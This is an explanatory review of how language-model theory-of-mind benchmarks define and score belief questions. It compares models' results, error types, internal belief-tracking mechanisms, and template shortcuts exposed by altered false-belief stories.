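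They also use only one mental state per conversation. In a conversation about beliefs, one character starts every thought with "I think" and the other starts every thought with "I think that he thinks" or "I think that she thinks". Desire questions are about a separate conversation, which uses "I want" and "I think that he wants". In belief questions, the wrong options come from the same conversation as the right one, so they also begin with "I think", and the difficulty is in matching a thought to the moment when the character had it.

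A character can finish a sentence that begins with "I think" with a guess about a fact, an opinion of the other person or a plan for what to say next. The other openings aren't much stricter. In a question that Gong and colleagues reproduce, Liam suspects that his friend Ethan is in trouble and presses him to say what is wrong. The question is how Liam feels. One option is that he feels frustrated that Ethan isn't open about his struggles, and worries that Ethan might be hiding something. Another is that he feels anxious about raising the subject but wants to help. Both count as emotions because they begin with "feels", but the first also contains a suspicion and the second a wish.

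The pooled ToMATO scores also combine simple and nested questions, and belief ranks near the bottom because of the nested ones. On first-order questions, such as what Liam thinks, all nine models in Gong and colleagues' paper did worst on knowledge and best on desire. On second-order questions, such as what Ethan thinks Liam thinks, six models did worst on belief, and the three from OpenAI did worst on intention. Qwen3-32B's belief score dropped from 77.3% on first-order questions to 59.9% on second-order questions, while its knowledge score dropped only from 74.7% to 68.0%.

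The advantage of desire is the most consistent result on this benchmark. Desire was the best first-order category for all eighteen models tested, including nine that Shinoda and colleagues tested for their own paper. They point out that small children also understand desires before beliefs, but the advantage doesn't hold for language models in general, since all nine models that Gong and colleagues tested did better on belief than on desire in ToMBench. A more likely explanation is that recognising what a speaker wanted at some point in a conversation is easier than choosing the best way to persuade somebody's father, as in ToMBench.

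The order was different again for humans. In a test by Shinoda and colleagues, people scored lowest on belief among the first-order categories, at 87.5%, and scored 96.9% on both knowledge and intention. Each category had only 32 questions, so the difference is three answers.

### CogToM and the developmental inversion

Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) drew on psychology to build *CogToM*, a much larger collection of 8,513 questions in Chinese and English, covering 46 tasks they adapted or invented. For nearly all the tasks, they wrote a few examples, had GPT-5.1 produce more in the same format, and had pairs of graduate students answer the resulting questions independently. A researcher then revised or discarded questions where the students and GPT-5.1 disagreed, or where a student had flagged a problem. The tasks fall into the seven ATOMS categories plus an eighth, "comprehensive", for tasks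 that mix several.

Six tasks fall under belief, with 1,748 questions in total. Two are the familiar tests involving a moved object or a misleading container, and a third adds a surprising turn of events to those stories. The other three cover nested beliefs, misunderstandings, and double bluffs, where each side expects the other to lie. Before the researchers settled disputed answers, the human annotators agreed on every double bluff but on fewer than three in four of the questions about nested beliefs and misunderstandings. Some of the questions that make the category hard are therefore hard for people too.

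Tong and colleagues tested 22 models, from Llama 2 (July 2023) to systems from late 2025. They instructed the models to answer with only a letter. Each model answered every question five times, with the options in a different order each time. Early models averaged around 50%, and the best passed 80%.

Most of the category results appear as plots, which are enough to show the general order. Emotion, desire and non-literal communication were easiest, with most scores between 80% and 95%. Belief and knowledge scores varied much more, with a large gap between the best and middling models. Percept scores were far below the rest, with a median of about 20%.

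That percept score is below the chance level of 25%, so many of the models were probably following a consistent wrong rule, such as describing the scene from the reader's viewpoint instead of the character's. The category has two tasks. In one, an object has different pictures on different sides, and the model is asked what somebody on another side sees. In the other, the model has to work out how a group of objects looks from a different position, and the prompt doesn't let it write out the steps before answering.

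The percept result also draws on fewer distinct questions than its total of 500, because 300 of them are variations on five examples. The researchers asked a language model for more versions of the task with several objects, but it couldn't produce usable ones, so they used a script to swap new nouns into their five examples. A model that misunderstands one arrangement will therefore get about sixty questions wrong. CogToM's lowest-scoring category also has no counterpart in ToMBench or ToMATO.

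Belief scores also vary widely between models on the other two benchmarks. In Gong and colleagues' ToMBench results, they ranged from 65.6% to 92.3% across the nine models, a difference of 27 points, compared with 8 for desire and 11 for emotion. On ToMATO, belief and knowledge tied for the widest range, at about 20 points. Belief is therefore one of the categories that best separate strong models from weak ones on all three benchmarks, and this finding is more consistent than belief's rank among the categories.

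In the CogToM result that has drawn the most interpretation, a considerable share of the models did better on tasks that children usually pass late than on tasks they pass early. Tong and colleagues call this a "developmental inversion". They picked a series of tasks and arranged it by the age at which children usually pass them, from the yummy-yucky task, in which the participant has to recognise that someone else wants a food the participant doesn't like, to a task about hidden emotions. Qwen-7B-Chat, an older and fairly small model, scored 5%, 28%, 52%, 40%, 68% and 71% from the earliest task to the latest.

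Newer models scored lower on the middle tasks. GPT-5.1 scored 62% on the see-know task, which covers how what a character has seen affects what the character knows and does, and 96% on hidden emotions. The order was reversed among the children in Wellman and Liu's scale, where 73% passed the knowledge-access task and 32% passed the hidden-emotion task. GPT-5.1 also drafted most of the see-know questions and their answers, so unfamiliar material is unlikely to explain its lower score on them.

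Tong and colleagues conclude that language models probably reach a "simulated" theory of mind by matching patterns in text, without the grounding in perception that children have. They compare this pattern to Moravec's paradox, the observation that adult reasoning is often easier to reproduce in machines than a small child's perception and movement.

The evidence fits that account, but the way the questions were written could also explain the result. ToMBench's questions about seeing and knowing and CogToM's see-know task are both based on Bradford Pillow's 1989 study of children. The 2023 version of GPT-4 got 92.5% of the ToMBench questions right, while GPT-5.1, a much stronger model, got 62% on CogToM's version. If models lacked the ability altogether, GPT-4 should have done poorly too.

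The inversion would also look much weaker with a different desire task at the start of the series. Desire is one of the three easiest categories on CogToM, and models averaged about 95% on a task about people with several desires at once, compared with about 60% on the yummy-yucky task. Qwen-7B-Chat's score of 5% is still far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model may have been choosing the food that most people would like, whatever the story said about the character.

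### Results from late 2026

The most recent comparison comes from *Jev-ToM*, published in October 2026. Its main subject is Jev, a "typed decision model" that takes a situation, a question and a list of options and returns a choice with probabilities instead of text. The paper compares Jev with four similar systems and seven ordinary language models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on samples from nine benchmarks. It regroups the questions into six capabilities.

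Jev's two lowest capabilities were belief and applying mental states, for example to predict what someone will do. Jev still ranked first among the twelve models on belief, so belief is a weakness relative to its own results on other capabilities, such as emotion (84.8%).

The mix of benchmarks accounts for at least part of the low belief score, so the score doesn't by itself show that belief is harder for models. The belief score averages questions from eight of the nine benchmarks, while the score for non-literal and socially sensitive language draws on only two. One of the eight is Hi-ToM, which has fifteen options per question and beliefs nested up to four deep. Jev scored 59.7% on Hi-ToM as a whole. The categories for feelings and wishes include no comparably difficult set of questions.

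GPT-5.6-Luna scored 73.8% on the ToMBench sample, 81.9% on the ToMATO sample and 81.5% on the CogToM sample. These scores are not obviously better than those of older models, though the samples make an exact comparison impossible.

The paper's entry for GPT-3.5 Turbo is probably wrong. Jev's own profile doesn't depend on it, but readers should be careful about the paper's comparisons between models. The paper reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, scored 81.6% on ToMATO and had a higher average over all nine benchmarks than GPT-5.6-Luna. Shinoda and colleagues had measured GPT-3.5 Turbo at 55.8% on ToMATO. An easier sample can't explain the difference, because GPT-4o mini scored about the same in both papers (75.1% and 73.5%). Chen and colleagues also measured the same version of GPT-3.5 Turbo at about 59% on ToMBench, compared with 75.1% in this paper.

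### What counts as a belief question

The three benchmarks differ in how a question gets the belief label:

| | ToMBench | ToMATO | CogToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the label | The psychological test that the question imitates | The character's thought began with "I think" | The psychological test that the question imitates |
| Usual subject | Where something is or what a container holds | Whatever was on the character's mind in the conversation | Where something is or what a container holds, plus misunderstandings and bluffs |
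| Source of a mistaken belief | Mostly something the character did not see | The other speaker's hidden thoughts, goal and personality | Mostly something the character did not see |
| Nested questions | Only about beliefs, inside the belief category | In every category | Inside the belief category, up to the third order |

About two thirds of the belief questions in both ToMBench and CogToM involve a moved object or a misleading container. ToMATO has no such questions. A high belief score on ToMBench therefore mainly reflects keeping track of objects and of who was in the room, while one on ToMATO reflects telling apart a person's successive thoughts. *Jev-ToM* leaves a benchmark's control questions out of its capability scores, whereas ToMBench counts the control question "Where is the sweatshirt now?" towards belief.

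Even ToMBench and CogToM, which share the ATOMS list of abilities, apply it differently. Both have an "unexpected outcome" task under belief, for the ability to understand broken expectations. In ToMBench, the questions are like the one about the birthday bicycle. Tong and colleagues write that they understand the task very differently. In CogToM, it starts with a story about a moved object or a misleading container and adds an unexpected event that the model must not be distracted by.

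CogToM does have questions like the one about the bicycle. In one, Xiaomei wins a singing competition, and while everyone applauds she lowers her head and grips the hem of her clothes. The correct explanation is that she is worried her good friend will be jealous or disappointed. Tong and colleagues classify this question under emotion. In ToMATO, the disappointed boy's thought would presumably have begun "I want a computer", and the question would have counted as desire.

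How questions are labeled affects the category scores. With every question weighted equally, the 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 83.9% on belief and 76.7% on emotion in ToMBench. If Chen and colleagues had put their hundred questions about broken expectations under emotion, as Tong and colleagues did with Xiaomei, GPT-4 would have scored 86.4% on belief and 74.2% on emotion with the same answers. The gap would have grown from 7 points to 12.

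## What a belief question demands and where models fail

The question "Where does Ann think the key is?" has a one-word answer that appears in the story, but finding it takes several separate steps, and a model can fail at any of them. A belief score counts all these errors together, so two models with the same score may have quite different problems.

### One story, step by step

The shed-key story is an **unexpected-transfer** story, meaning that someone moves an object while another character is away. The reader has to record the events and decide who perceived each one:

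| Event | Ann | Bob | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann puts the key in the tin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ann leaves for work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bob moves the key to the drawer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Carla watches Bob from the hallway | No | No | Yes |

Each character believes the key is where the last move they perceived left it. Ann believes it is in the tin, and she would still believe so if Bob moved it five more times without her noticing. The reader has to keep her belief separate from where the key really is, which is harder than it sounds because the drawer is both the true location and the most recent one.

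A second-order question depends on fewer events. To work out where Bob thinks Carla thinks the key is, the reader keeps only the events that Bob noticed Carla perceiving, which leaves out the move to the drawer. Finally, the reader must give the answer in the required format, such as a letter.

These steps set out what the right answer depends on, but people and models may reach it some other way. For example, a model that always names the first hiding place would also get Ann's belief right.

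Many questions skip a step, which helps locate a failure. "Where is the key?" can be answered from the events alone. "Ann thinks the key is in the tin. Where does Ann think it is?" can be answered without working out who saw what. If a model does well on questions that skip a step and badly on similar questions that include it, that step is probably the problem.

Gong and colleagues took a more direct route and read the reasoning that models had written before giving wrong answers. Besides a habit of working backwards from the answer options, they found five kinds of error:

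| Error | Example | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence grounding | The model picks a red basket because it sounds plausible | Recording events |
| State tracking | Owen left before the last move, but the model assumes he knows about it | Deciding who perceived what; stopping the belief there |
| Perspective attribution | Asked what A thinks B believes, the model gives A's own belief | Keeping viewpoints apart; nesting |
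| Discourse misinterpretation | A character claims the object is somewhere, and the model takes this as true and as known to all | Recording events; deciding who knows what |
| Commonsense and causal | The model treats an ordinary chat as a negotiation and reads caution into it | None of the above |

Commonsense errors matter in conversations like ToMATO's, though it is not obvious how they would arise in a story about a moved key. Gong and colleagues list errors that models can make at each of these steps, but they don't report how often each error occurred, so we can't tell which step causes the most errors.

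### Who perceived what

The FANToM benchmark includes belief questions and access questions about part of a conversation that a participant missed. Anyone who kept track of who was present can answer both kinds, so the benchmark has a strict score that counts a set of questions about one fact only if the model answers all of them correctly. In 2023 the best model, GPT-4, did this for 12.3% of the sets, compared with 87.5% for people.

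A model could fail on the strict score by losing track of who was present or by wrongly inferring what the characters believe. *Perceptions to Beliefs* separated these two causes by adding notes on who perceived what to FANToM and to ToMi, an older benchmark of stories about moved objects. According to *OmniToM*, the study found that models may identify what a character perceived and still struggle to infer the resulting belief.

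*OmniToM* requires nearly the full table of events and characters. In its first task, a model lists the facts and every character's relevant beliefs, including nested ones, for each of 895 ToMBench stories. In its second task, the model receives a finished list of about 25 entries per story and labels each entry in seven ways, including whether the belief is true, how the character came by it, and whether one, several or all of the characters have access to it.

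The score for the first task, called $F_1$, combines precision ($P$), the share of the model's entries that match a reference list, with recall ($R$), the share of the reference list that the model found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Gemini-2.5 Pro did best, at 61.63%. On the labelling task, Gemini-2.5 Flash came first with 85.95%. Of the seven labels, both Gemini models and GPT-5 were least accurate on access. No model got more than 74.59% of the access labels right, and always choosing the most common label would have scored 50%.

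The 61.63% isn't the share of beliefs the model understood, because a model loses marks for leaving out things too obvious to mention, such as the fact that two characters are colleagues. The result also depends on the judge. GPT-5 decided which entries matched, and every score the researchers rechecked with Llama 3.3 was 14 to 19 points higher.

A comparison within the same stories is more informative. These are results for *OmniToM*'s 97 false-belief stories:

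| Model | ToMBench questions answered correctly | Access labels correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 Pro | 91.4% | 71.6% |
| Gemini-2.5 Flash | 91.8% | 63.1% |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 89.7% | 55.8% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 88.7% | 54.1% |

All four models answered about nine in ten of the questions correctly but made far more mistakes about who had access to what. The paper describes cases where a model answered every question about a story correctly but credited a character with knowing about an event that happened while the character was absent. A high belief score on ToMBench is therefore weak evidence that a model has an accurate record of who knows what.

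The label scores probably exaggerate the problem, though. *OmniToM* counts a belief as private if the character hasn't shared it, even when the event happened in front of everyone. A model that took "public" to mean "everybody saw it" would lose marks even if it understood the story, and the models got no worked examples to learn the convention from. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also produced the reference labels, after matching human annotators on 94.42% of the labels in 21 trial stories. These labeling issues don't account as easily for the errors about absent characters, but the paper doesn't report how common those errors are.

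### Keeping a belief apart from reality

In *OmniToM*, models are more likely to mislabel a false belief as true than a true one as false. Mistral-Small correctly labelled 97% of the true beliefs but only 46% of the false ones. For GPT-5 the figures were 85% and 61%. Gemini-2.5 Pro had the smallest gap, at 94% and 86%. False beliefs make up less than 4% of the list, so a model that rarely identifies them can still get a good overall score for this label.

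Models also had trouble with outdated or remembered beliefs, which reflect an earlier point in the story. Gemini-2.5 Pro labelled 71% of them correctly, and GPT-5 65%. Llama-3.3 70B got none right, but it gave nearly every belief in the benchmark the same neutral label, so its score may only show that it did not use the label for these beliefs.

ToMATO shows that models struggle with false beliefs even when no object is moved. Shinoda and colleagues isolated 806 second-order questions in which one speaker is wrong about the other's mental state. The correct answer is the mistaken view, so a model that answers with the other speaker's actual mental state gets the question wrong.

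| Category of the inner state | GPT-4o mini, all second-order questions | GPT-4o mini, false beliefs | People, all second-order questions | People, false beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 65.2% | 60.2% | 87.5% | 84.4% |
| Intention | 64.9% | 47.4% | 93.8% | 78.1% |
| Desire | 75.7% | 71.8% | 84.4% | 78.1% |
| Emotion | 71.9% | 72.0% | 81.2% | 71.9% |
| Knowledge | 69.6% | 58.6% | 87.5% | 93.8% |

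GPT-4o mini scored lower on false beliefs than on true ones in every category except emotion, with the biggest drop on intentions. The other eight models that Shinoda and colleagues tested scored lower on false beliefs in all five categories, and each also dropped most on intentions. People's scores also dropped most on intentions, although they answered only 32 questions in each cell of the table. The false-belief questions about intentions may simply be harder.

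A question went into the subset only if both GPT-4o mini and most of the human annotators labelled the speaker as having misunderstood. This should have favoured GPT-4o mini, since it removed misunderstandings that the model had missed, but the model's scores still fell.

These results make it harder to treat belief as a separate category. On a benchmark that tests false beliefs only under the belief label, a model that can't set reality aside will look bad at belief and fine at everything else. In ToMATO, the same weakness also lowers its scores for intention, desire and knowledge.

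### Stated beliefs, and the difference between believing and knowing

The simplest way to test whether a model can set reality aside is to state a belief outright and ask about it. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, took 500 true sentences from fields such as history and medicine, changed each one slightly to make a false counterpart, and put them all into short templates. One template is "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?", where p is one of the sentences. The answer is always yes. There is no story to follow, so the model only has to report what it has just read.

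Fifteen models from the GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 generation averaged 92.1% accuracy when the speaker's stated belief was true and 54.4% when it was false. When told that the speaker believes knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, GPT-4o replied that it couldn't determine whether the speaker believed it. Average accuracy was 80.7% when a third person held the false belief ("James believes that p. Does James believe that p?").

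A general inability to represent false beliefs should affect both versions equally, because both state the belief and require the model to set the truth aside. The 26-point difference more likely arises because developers train chat models to correct users' mistakes, and "Do I believe this?" sounds like an invitation to check a fact. The third-person score is the better guide to how models handle false beliefs in stories. Even in that version, models answer almost one question in five incorrectly, although each question states the belief it asks about.

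Suzgun and colleagues also tested whether models respect the rule that nobody can know something false. Models often failed to apply it consistently to nested statements, such as "James knows that Mary knows that p". They also confirmed true sentences more often when the speaker had introduced them with "I know" (92.1%) than when the sentences stood alone (85.7%), although the facts were the same. Suzgun and colleagues set no fixed answer for false sentences introduced with "I know", because such statements contradict themselves.

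The models are now two generations old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. But comparing first-person and third-person versions is still a good way to distinguish a problem with beliefs from a habit of correcting people.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Hi-ToM isolates nesting by asking questions at five depths about the same kind of story. In an example that Gong and colleagues reproduce, Sophia, Jacob, Lily, Lucas and Alexander are in a bathroom with a green pepper in a blue suitcase. Sophia moves the pepper to a blue bottle and leaves. Jacob leaves without touching it. Lily moves it to a green pantry and leaves, and then Lucas leaves. Alexander puts it back in the blue suitcase and leaves. The model picks from fifteen containers, so guessing would score about 7%.

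| Model | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 99.6% | 91.2% | 73.3% | 62.5% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4o | 97.9% | 69.2% | 57.1% | 40.8% | 38.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.8% | 76.2% | 50.8% | 29.2% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97.9% | 65.0% | 60.0% | 63.3% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 97.1% | 62.9% | 54.6% | 37.9% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 100% | 77.5% | 60.0% | 57.9% | 44.6% |

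Nearly all models correctly identified where the pepper really was, and most became less accurate with each added layer of belief. DeepSeek-V3 instead lost a third of its accuracy as soon as a question involved any belief, and almost none with further layers.

A flat profile like this is possible because deeper nesting doesn't always require more work. Suppose that everyone starts in the same room, sees whatever happens there until they leave, and never comes back or discusses it. The events that Alexander saw Lucas see Lily see Jacob see are then the events up to the moment when the first of the four left. If $t_1, \dots, t_n$ are the times at which the characters named in the question leave, and $\text{place}(t)$ is where the object is at time $t$, then the answer at any depth is

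$$\text{place}\big(\min(t_1, \dots, t_n)\big)$$

Jacob left first, when the pepper was in the bottle, so the fourth-order answer is the bottle. A model that used this rule would do about equally well at every order above zero. DeepSeek-V3 may use it, but that is a guess, and the rule fails in the Hi-ToM stories where characters lie to each other.

Part of the decline in the reasoning models may come from the 2,048-token limit on answers, which is roughly 8,000 to 9,000 characters of English. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters and become more common at higher orders. Gong and colleagues interpret this as overthinking, but the same pattern would appear if the model reached the limit before it could answer. When they cut off Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its overall Hi-ToM score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, which fits both explanations.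 GPT-4o isn't a reasoning model and still dropped from 69% to 38% between orders one and four, so the limit can't account for the whole decline.

The mistakes aren't all on the same questions either. Of the 240 fourth-order questions, Qwen3-32B got 58 right both with and without reasoning, another 49 only with it, and another 39 only without it. At least one setting was right on 61% of the questions, although neither got above 45% alone. If the model simply lacked the concept of a fourth-order belief, its answers shouldn't differ this much between settings.

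Even the first layer is difficult in real conversations. In *Views Are My Own, but Also Yours*, Soubki, Murzaku and colleagues (2024) built yes-or-no questions from four recorded telephone calls whose speakers weren't being tested on theory of mind. In one call, A asks whether B has stopped smoking, and B says no. The question is what A believes about B's smoking before and after hearing the answer.

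| | First order | Second order | Third order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023 version) | 65.5% | 62.5% | 62.1% |
| People | 85.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% |

GPT-4's score fell only about three points between the first and third orders, but guessing would have given 50%, so it had little room to fall. The human scores come from just 20 questions per order. Some of the wording is also hard for reasons unrelated to minds. One question is whether B believes that A believes it is "certainly not true that B is now not smoking", and many people would struggle to work out that double negative in their heads.

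*OmniToM* doesn't show a steady decline with depth either. Six of nine models were slightly better at listing nested beliefs than first-order ones. Together, these results suggest that models are less accurate about anyone's beliefs than about facts on every test, while the effect of further nesting depends on the stories.

### Losing track of events as a rival explanation

Factual questions are the usual way to check whether models fail belief questions only because they are bad at following events. On Hi-ToM, o3 got 0.4% of the factual questions wrong and 8.8% of the first-order belief questions. Qwen3-8B without reasoning got 15% of the factual questions wrong and 33% of the belief questions. Trouble following events clearly explains some of the smaller model's errors on belief questions, but on these figures it explains less than half of them.

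In *OmniToM*, too, all nine models scored lower on listing first-order beliefs than on listing the facts of a story. Gemini-2.5 Pro scored 78.49% on facts and 52.90% on beliefs. The gap was smallest for the two Llama models, at about 9 and 11 points, because they also did poorly on the facts. Part of the gap comes from the task itself, since the facts are written in the story, while there are many reasonable ways to list what a character believes. Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, similarly report that reading comprehension improved over time across open-weight models while theory of mind lagged behind.

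The factual questions on Hi-ToM are a weaker check than they seem. A model can say where the pepper really is by finding the last move, but to say where Jacob thinks it is, the model has to work out where the pepper was halfway through the story. A fairer comparison would be "Where was the pepper when Jacob left?", which requires the same earlier position but no reasoning about beliefs. Bloom and German made a similar point about children, who also fail when they have to say what an out-of-date photograph shows. Gong and colleagues report no results for such a question, so their Hi-ToM scores can't distinguish trouble with beliefs from trouble with earlier states of the world.

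Models also struggle with false beliefs outside the moved-object stories. *Belief in the Machine* requires no event tracking, yet models still made mistakes when a stated belief was false. In ToMATO, both speakers hear the whole conversation, and false beliefs still lowered nearly every score. Poor event tracking can't explain either result, so setting reality aside seems to be a separate difficulty.

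### How models store and retrieve a character's belief

Researchers can also look inside a model while it answers. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave models, mainly Llama-3-70B-Instruct, very short stories. In one, Bob fills one container with beer, Carla fills another with coffee, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. The researchers ran the model on two slightly different stories, copied part of its internal activity from one run into the other, and observed how the answer changed.

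The mechanism Prakash and colleagues found resembles looking something up by its position in a list. As the model reads, it marks each character, container and drink as first or second. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks for Carla and her container next to the mark for the drink. When the question names Carla and the container, the model uses their marks to find the drink's mark, then uses that mark to retrieve the word itself. They call each retrieval a **lookback**.

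One experiment is evidence that the model stores positions. The correct answer in the original story was coffee, the second drink mentioned. In the other story it was tea, the first drink mentioned. Copying activity in the model's late layers from the other story into the original changed the answer to "tea", as expected if the word itself had been copied. Copying activity in the middle layers changed it to "beer", which was correct in neither story. Beer was the first drink in the original, so the activity copied from the middle layers must have represented something like "the first drink".

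The model uses another lookback to track who can see whom. If the story says that Bob can see Carla's actions, the model creates a marker for that relation and later uses it to bring information about Carla into its answer about Bob. This matches the step of deciding who perceived what, except that here the story states who can see whom, whereas a model reading the shed-key story has to infer it from Ann leaving the house.

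Prakash and colleagues analysed 80 stories that the model had answered correctly, so their account of its success explains little about its failures. The stories also test ignorance more than false belief. A character who can't see the other's actions has no belief about the other container, so the right answer is "unknown".

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models a text in which Anna believes a cup is blue but it is really red. They found that the model holds the colour in one small part of its internal activity, which they call a slot. Another part, the router, selects between Anna's belief and reality at the point where the question ends.

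Beliefs and facts seem to use the same slot. Steele and colleagues designed a change to alter answers about Anna's belief, and it also altered answers about the real colour, with 87% to 95% of its normal effect. The router works differently. When they copied its activity from a belief question about another object into a question about the cup, the answer switched from red to blue and never to the other object's colour. Removing the belief router from one model, OLMo-2-7B, cut its accuracy on belief questions from 95.6% to zero.

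This suggests an explanation for the most common mistake on false-belief questions. If a model says that Ann thinks the key is in the drawer, it may still have a usable record of her belief that the key is in the tin, but have selected the real location instead. The models favoured reality by default. Given only "The cup is", they completed it with the real colour between 75% and 100% of the time.

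A result from Steele and colleagues on second-order beliefs fits this idea. When asked what colour Anna thinks Ben has in mind, the basic version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, answered correctly only 9% of the time and usually named the actual colour instead. When prompted to work out Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it, it was right almost every time. The instruction-trained version scored 94% without such help. The basic model apparently had the ability, but the plain question didn't bring it out.

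They also compared stated beliefs with beliefs the model has to infer from what a character saw. The model stores both kinds in largely the same slot. Changing which event the character saw changed the inferred belief in 99% of cases and left a stated belief almost unchanged, as it should. So even a modest-sized model can link perception to belief in a three-sentence story.

The internal experiments cover only a handful of sentence patterns and models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. It isn't clear that the same mechanism is at work when a much larger model reads a long conversation. The behaviour of small models is also fragile. Llama-3.1-8B got 88% right on second-order questions about an object's properties, but only about 60% when the story was about a moved object.

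### Frontier models in 2026

Larger models have solved the short versions. GPT-4o made no mistakes on Steele and colleagues' painted cups, including the second-order questions, though it was asked only 60 questions of each kind. Conversations are still harder. On a sample of 174 of FANToM's 870 question sets, GPT-5.5 got every question in a set right 67.4% of the time. GPT-4 scored 12.3% on the full benchmark in 2023. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored above 60% on the sample. People scored 87.5% under the original marking scheme, but another language model marked the newer models' answers, so the size of the remaining gap is uncertain.

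The remaining problem is mostly about who had access to what information. The models did better at choosing between two accounts of what a character believes than at listing everyone who knew a given fact, while people do about equally well on both. Some errors went in the direction *OmniToM* would predict, as when Claude Opus 4.8 credited a man who joined late with knowing about a volunteering trip that the others had discussed before he arrived. Others went the opposite way. GPT-5.5 left people off the list because they hadn't explicitly confirmed what they had plainly heard.

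Some of the remaining errors may be faults in the benchmark. In one conversation, Elena hears about Collin's family tradition for New Year's Eve and leaves. Nina then arrives and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes that Nina doesn't know about the tradition, because she wasn't there when it was discussed. A model answered that Collin believes she does know, since he seems to have mistaken her for Elena. The model's answer is arguably better, because the question is about Collin's beliefs, and he thought he was talking to Elena.

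## Why some belief questions are easy: familiar stories, templates and answer options

A model can answer a belief question correctly without working out what anyone believes. On ToMBench's stories about moved objects and misleading containers, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 88.2%, slightly above the graduate students' 86.8%. Chen and colleagues didn't take this as a sign of human-level theory of mind, because psychologists have published many such stories, which the model had probably trained on, and the stories follow a strict template. Multiple-choice options can also help a model, because the right option may share words with the story or the question.

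### Familiar stories and fixed templates

To see whether models knew the published tests, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 for an example of the Sally–Anne test with its answer. Both produced the marble, the basket and the box, and the right answer. This shows that the models had come across the test, but not that they rely on memory, since a psychology student could do the same. Chen and colleagues wrote all the ToMBench stories from scratch to rule out memorised answers. They also planned to release the questions, so newer models may have seen them, but that would help in every category, not only belief.

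New wording doesn't remove the template, however. GPT-4's scores for each ability make it possible to compare the templated belief questions with the rest:

| Belief questions in ToMBench | Number | GPT-4 | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved objects and misleading containers | 600 | 88.2% | 86.8% |
| All others | 282 | 74.8% | 90.4% |

GPT-4 did 13 points worse on the other questions. Those questions aren't harder in general, since the students did slightly better on them. Familiarity with the template would produce this pattern, but so would a real difference in ability, if GPT-4 were good at keeping track of objects and poor at reading social situations.

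The details of a story can also give the answer away. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, imagine that Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model could correctly answer that Anne will look in the kitchen simply because forks are usually there.

### One altered story, worked through

Suppose a model has learned a single rule from all these stories, that people look for a thing where it was first put. For Ann in the shed-key story, the rule gives the correct answer, "the tin".

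The rule gives the wrong answer if one sentence is added to the story: "Bob phones Ann at work to say that he has moved the key to the drawer, and she believes him." Ann hasn't seen the move, but she has heard about it, so she thinks the key is in the drawer. The rule still gives "the tin", because the first hiding place hasn't changed.

Other small changes have the same effect. The table also includes a model that ignores minds altogether and always names the key's real location:

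| Version | Correct answer | First-place rule | Real-location rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: where does Ann think the key is? | Tin | Tin | Drawer |
| Bob phones Ann about the move | Drawer | Tin | Drawer |
| Ann watches the move before she leaves | Drawer | Tin | Drawer |
| Original story, but the question is where Bob thinks the key is | Drawer | Tin | Drawer |

The first-place rule gives the right answer only for the original false-belief story, while the real-location rule gives it for all the altered stories. Testing a model only on altered stories is therefore no better than testing it only on false-belief stories. Correct answers on both kinds are needed to rule out both rules.

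### Kosinski, Ullman and the stress tests

In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 could solve false-belief tasks about as well as nine-year-old children. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) report in *Understanding Large Language Models* that a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks for the version Kosinski published in 2024. GPT-4 solved 75% of them, a score comparable to that of six-year-olds. Kosinski argued that we must either accept that language models have theory of mind or doubt that the tests measure it in people.

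Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, took two of Kosinski's stories and changed small details. In the first story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn with "chocolate" on the label. She can't see inside, and she reads the label. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99% as the end of the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of". In the second, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. These are GPT-3.5's answers after each change:

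| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam it holds popcorn, and she believes her | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's two containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is in the first one | 94% |
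| The cat sits *on* the containers, and John looks around the room | John thinks it is on the basket | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat to the box | John thinks it is in the basket | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks it is in the basket | 99% |

All eight answers are wrong, and all fit the template. The question about Mark is the most informative because it requires no extra inference. He moved the cat himself, so a model that tracked who did what at all should get it right.

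Even the spacing of the text affected the model's answer. When Ullman asked what Sam loves eating in the transparent-bag story, GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn, the right answer, at 58%. An earlier version of his paper had reported the opposite preference, and he traced the difference to a double space before one sentence.

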